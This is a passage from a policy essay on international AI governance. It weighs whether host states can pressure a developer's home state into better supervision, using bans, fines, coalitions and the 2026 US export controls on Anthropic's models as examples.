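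The EU does judge countries in another field, data protection. The Commission decides whether a foreign country protects personal data adequately, and if it does, companies can send data there without extra safeguards. In 2015 and 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the decisions approving transfers to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. The home state then changed its own rules to meet the host's condition: President Biden set new limits on that surveillance by executive order in 2022, and the Commission approved transfers again in 2023. This example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because companies had other legal ways to send data in the meantime, so neither side had to endure a complete stop.

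An AI version could offer lighter duties to developers from countries with good supervisors. The AI Office might accept A's test results instead of repeating the tests, if A shared its evidence and warned the EU of accidents. D would then have a reason to want a better supervisor in A, and the EU would not have to ban anything.

### What B loses by refusing

A ban would deprive D of some customers, but it may harm B more. A Council of the EU document on cybersecurity acknowledges that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU. If B bans D's models, its companies lose a tool that their foreign competitors keep, and its security services lose it while attackers abroad may still use it. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and a government that was trying to repair its networks would be reluctant to refuse such an offer.

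Events in June 2026 showed the other side of this dependence. The American order that stopped Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, even its own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the US government. The reported terms did not require anyone to tell other governments.

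Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily (2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". In banking, the host state decides whether to open its market, and the home state worries about being shut out. In this case the home state had withheld the product and the host states wanted it back, so a threat to refuse the next model would not have been very convincing that month.

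A could also respond to a ban by imposing tariffs, restricting chips, or cutting B off from D's rivals as well. American officials might face a legal challenge if they did this through export controls, since Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented use of those laws, aimed at the mere use of a model. But B could not count on an American court to stop them in time.

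### Whether B could detect use

B can block D's website, forbid local firms to pay D, and tell app stores to remove its products. Large companies would mostly obey, because they have auditors and something to lose. Individuals could connect through a server in another country, and a firm might not know that software it bought abroad sends queries to D's model. If D has published the weights, B can hardly stop anyone from using them.

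B should treat the ban as a bargaining tool and not as protection. Even if many users evade it, the ban can still put pressure on D, because most of the revenue comes from customers who obey the law. But it would do little to keep B safe, because the people who want help with a pathogen are the ones who will evade it. B would also remain exposed to attacks from abroad and to accidents with models that D never offered for sale.

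### Several hosts acting together

Suppose adequate supervision would cost A and its developers 18 a year, mostly through slower releases. The developers earn 5 a year in each of eight similar host states, and each host gains 9 a year from using their models.

| Hosts that refuse | Yearly loss to A's developers | Yearly loss to each refusing host | Does A gain by supervising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | No |
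| 3 | 15 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| 8 | 40 | 9 | Yes |

A host that acts alone loses more than A does. If four hosts act together, they can make A give way, though each still loses as much as it would alone while the ban lasts. If better supervision is worth 3 a year to each host and A gives way after one year, each recovers its loss in three years. If A retaliates with tariffs that cost each host another 6, recovery takes five years, which is longer than many governments stay in office.

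With exactly four hosts, A needs to win back only one. It could do so by offering early access to the next model, and the loss to A's developers would then fall to 15, below the cost of supervision. The other hosts would have gone without the models for nothing. This is why Trager and colleagues wanted enforcement to be a condition of certification. A coalition with more members than it needs would also be safer, but the larger it is, the more each member is tempted to leave the refusing to the others.

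Hosts can improve these odds by choosing measures that harm D more than they harm the hosts. A fine brings B money and lets its users keep the model, which helps explain why fines appeal to the EU. B could also bar D only from government contracts, or delay only D's newest model and keep the previous one. Such measures exert less pressure than a full ban, but A knows that governments are more likely to carry them out.

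### A small coalition or everyone

Trager and colleagues recommended a global summit, and suggested that a smaller group might begin in parallel and admit others later. They thought a small group might be necessary for a near-term agreement. It could also help the wider negotiations, because a state blocking them would know that the others could turn to the smaller group instead. Banking supervision developed this way, starting with the Group of Ten.

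The obvious members would be hosts with large markets and some ability to test models, such as the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada. They could agree on one set of questions for home states and accept each other's assessments. A developer would then prepare one file instead of four, so even D might benefit.

The case against a small group is that it may strengthen whoever stays out. If the group refused American models but not Chinese ones, or the reverse, customers would move to the other country's developers, and the home state under pressure would call the refusal industrial policy. A developer might also release its best models elsewhere first, or move some work to a country outside the group. The United States and China could each gather its own group of followers, with separate standards and no exchange of warnings between the two groups.

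A frontier developer cannot move as easily as BCCI moved its records to Abu Dhabi, because it needs enormous data centres, a supply of chips and several thousand specialists. Its present home state might also forbid the move. Losing customers to a rival is a more serious danger than relocation, and the only good answer is to apply the same test to every home state, including those inside the group. France, for example, could hardly demand a report on OpenAI from Washington if it refused to write one on Mistral.

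Membership for the United States would change the group's purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. This might give allies better information and more dependable access to models, which is valuable after June 2026. But a group led by the largest home state would be unlikely to refuse that state's developers, and China would have good reason to see it as a bloc against itself. A coalition of hosts without the United States would have less technology, but it would be freer to ask the American and Chinese governments the same questions.

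European leaders have so far preferred to approach the developers directly. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, an idea that Amodei had proposed and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported. Companies can make such a commitment faster than governments can, but they can also abandon it faster, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. If they did, the hosts would again have no state to complain to.
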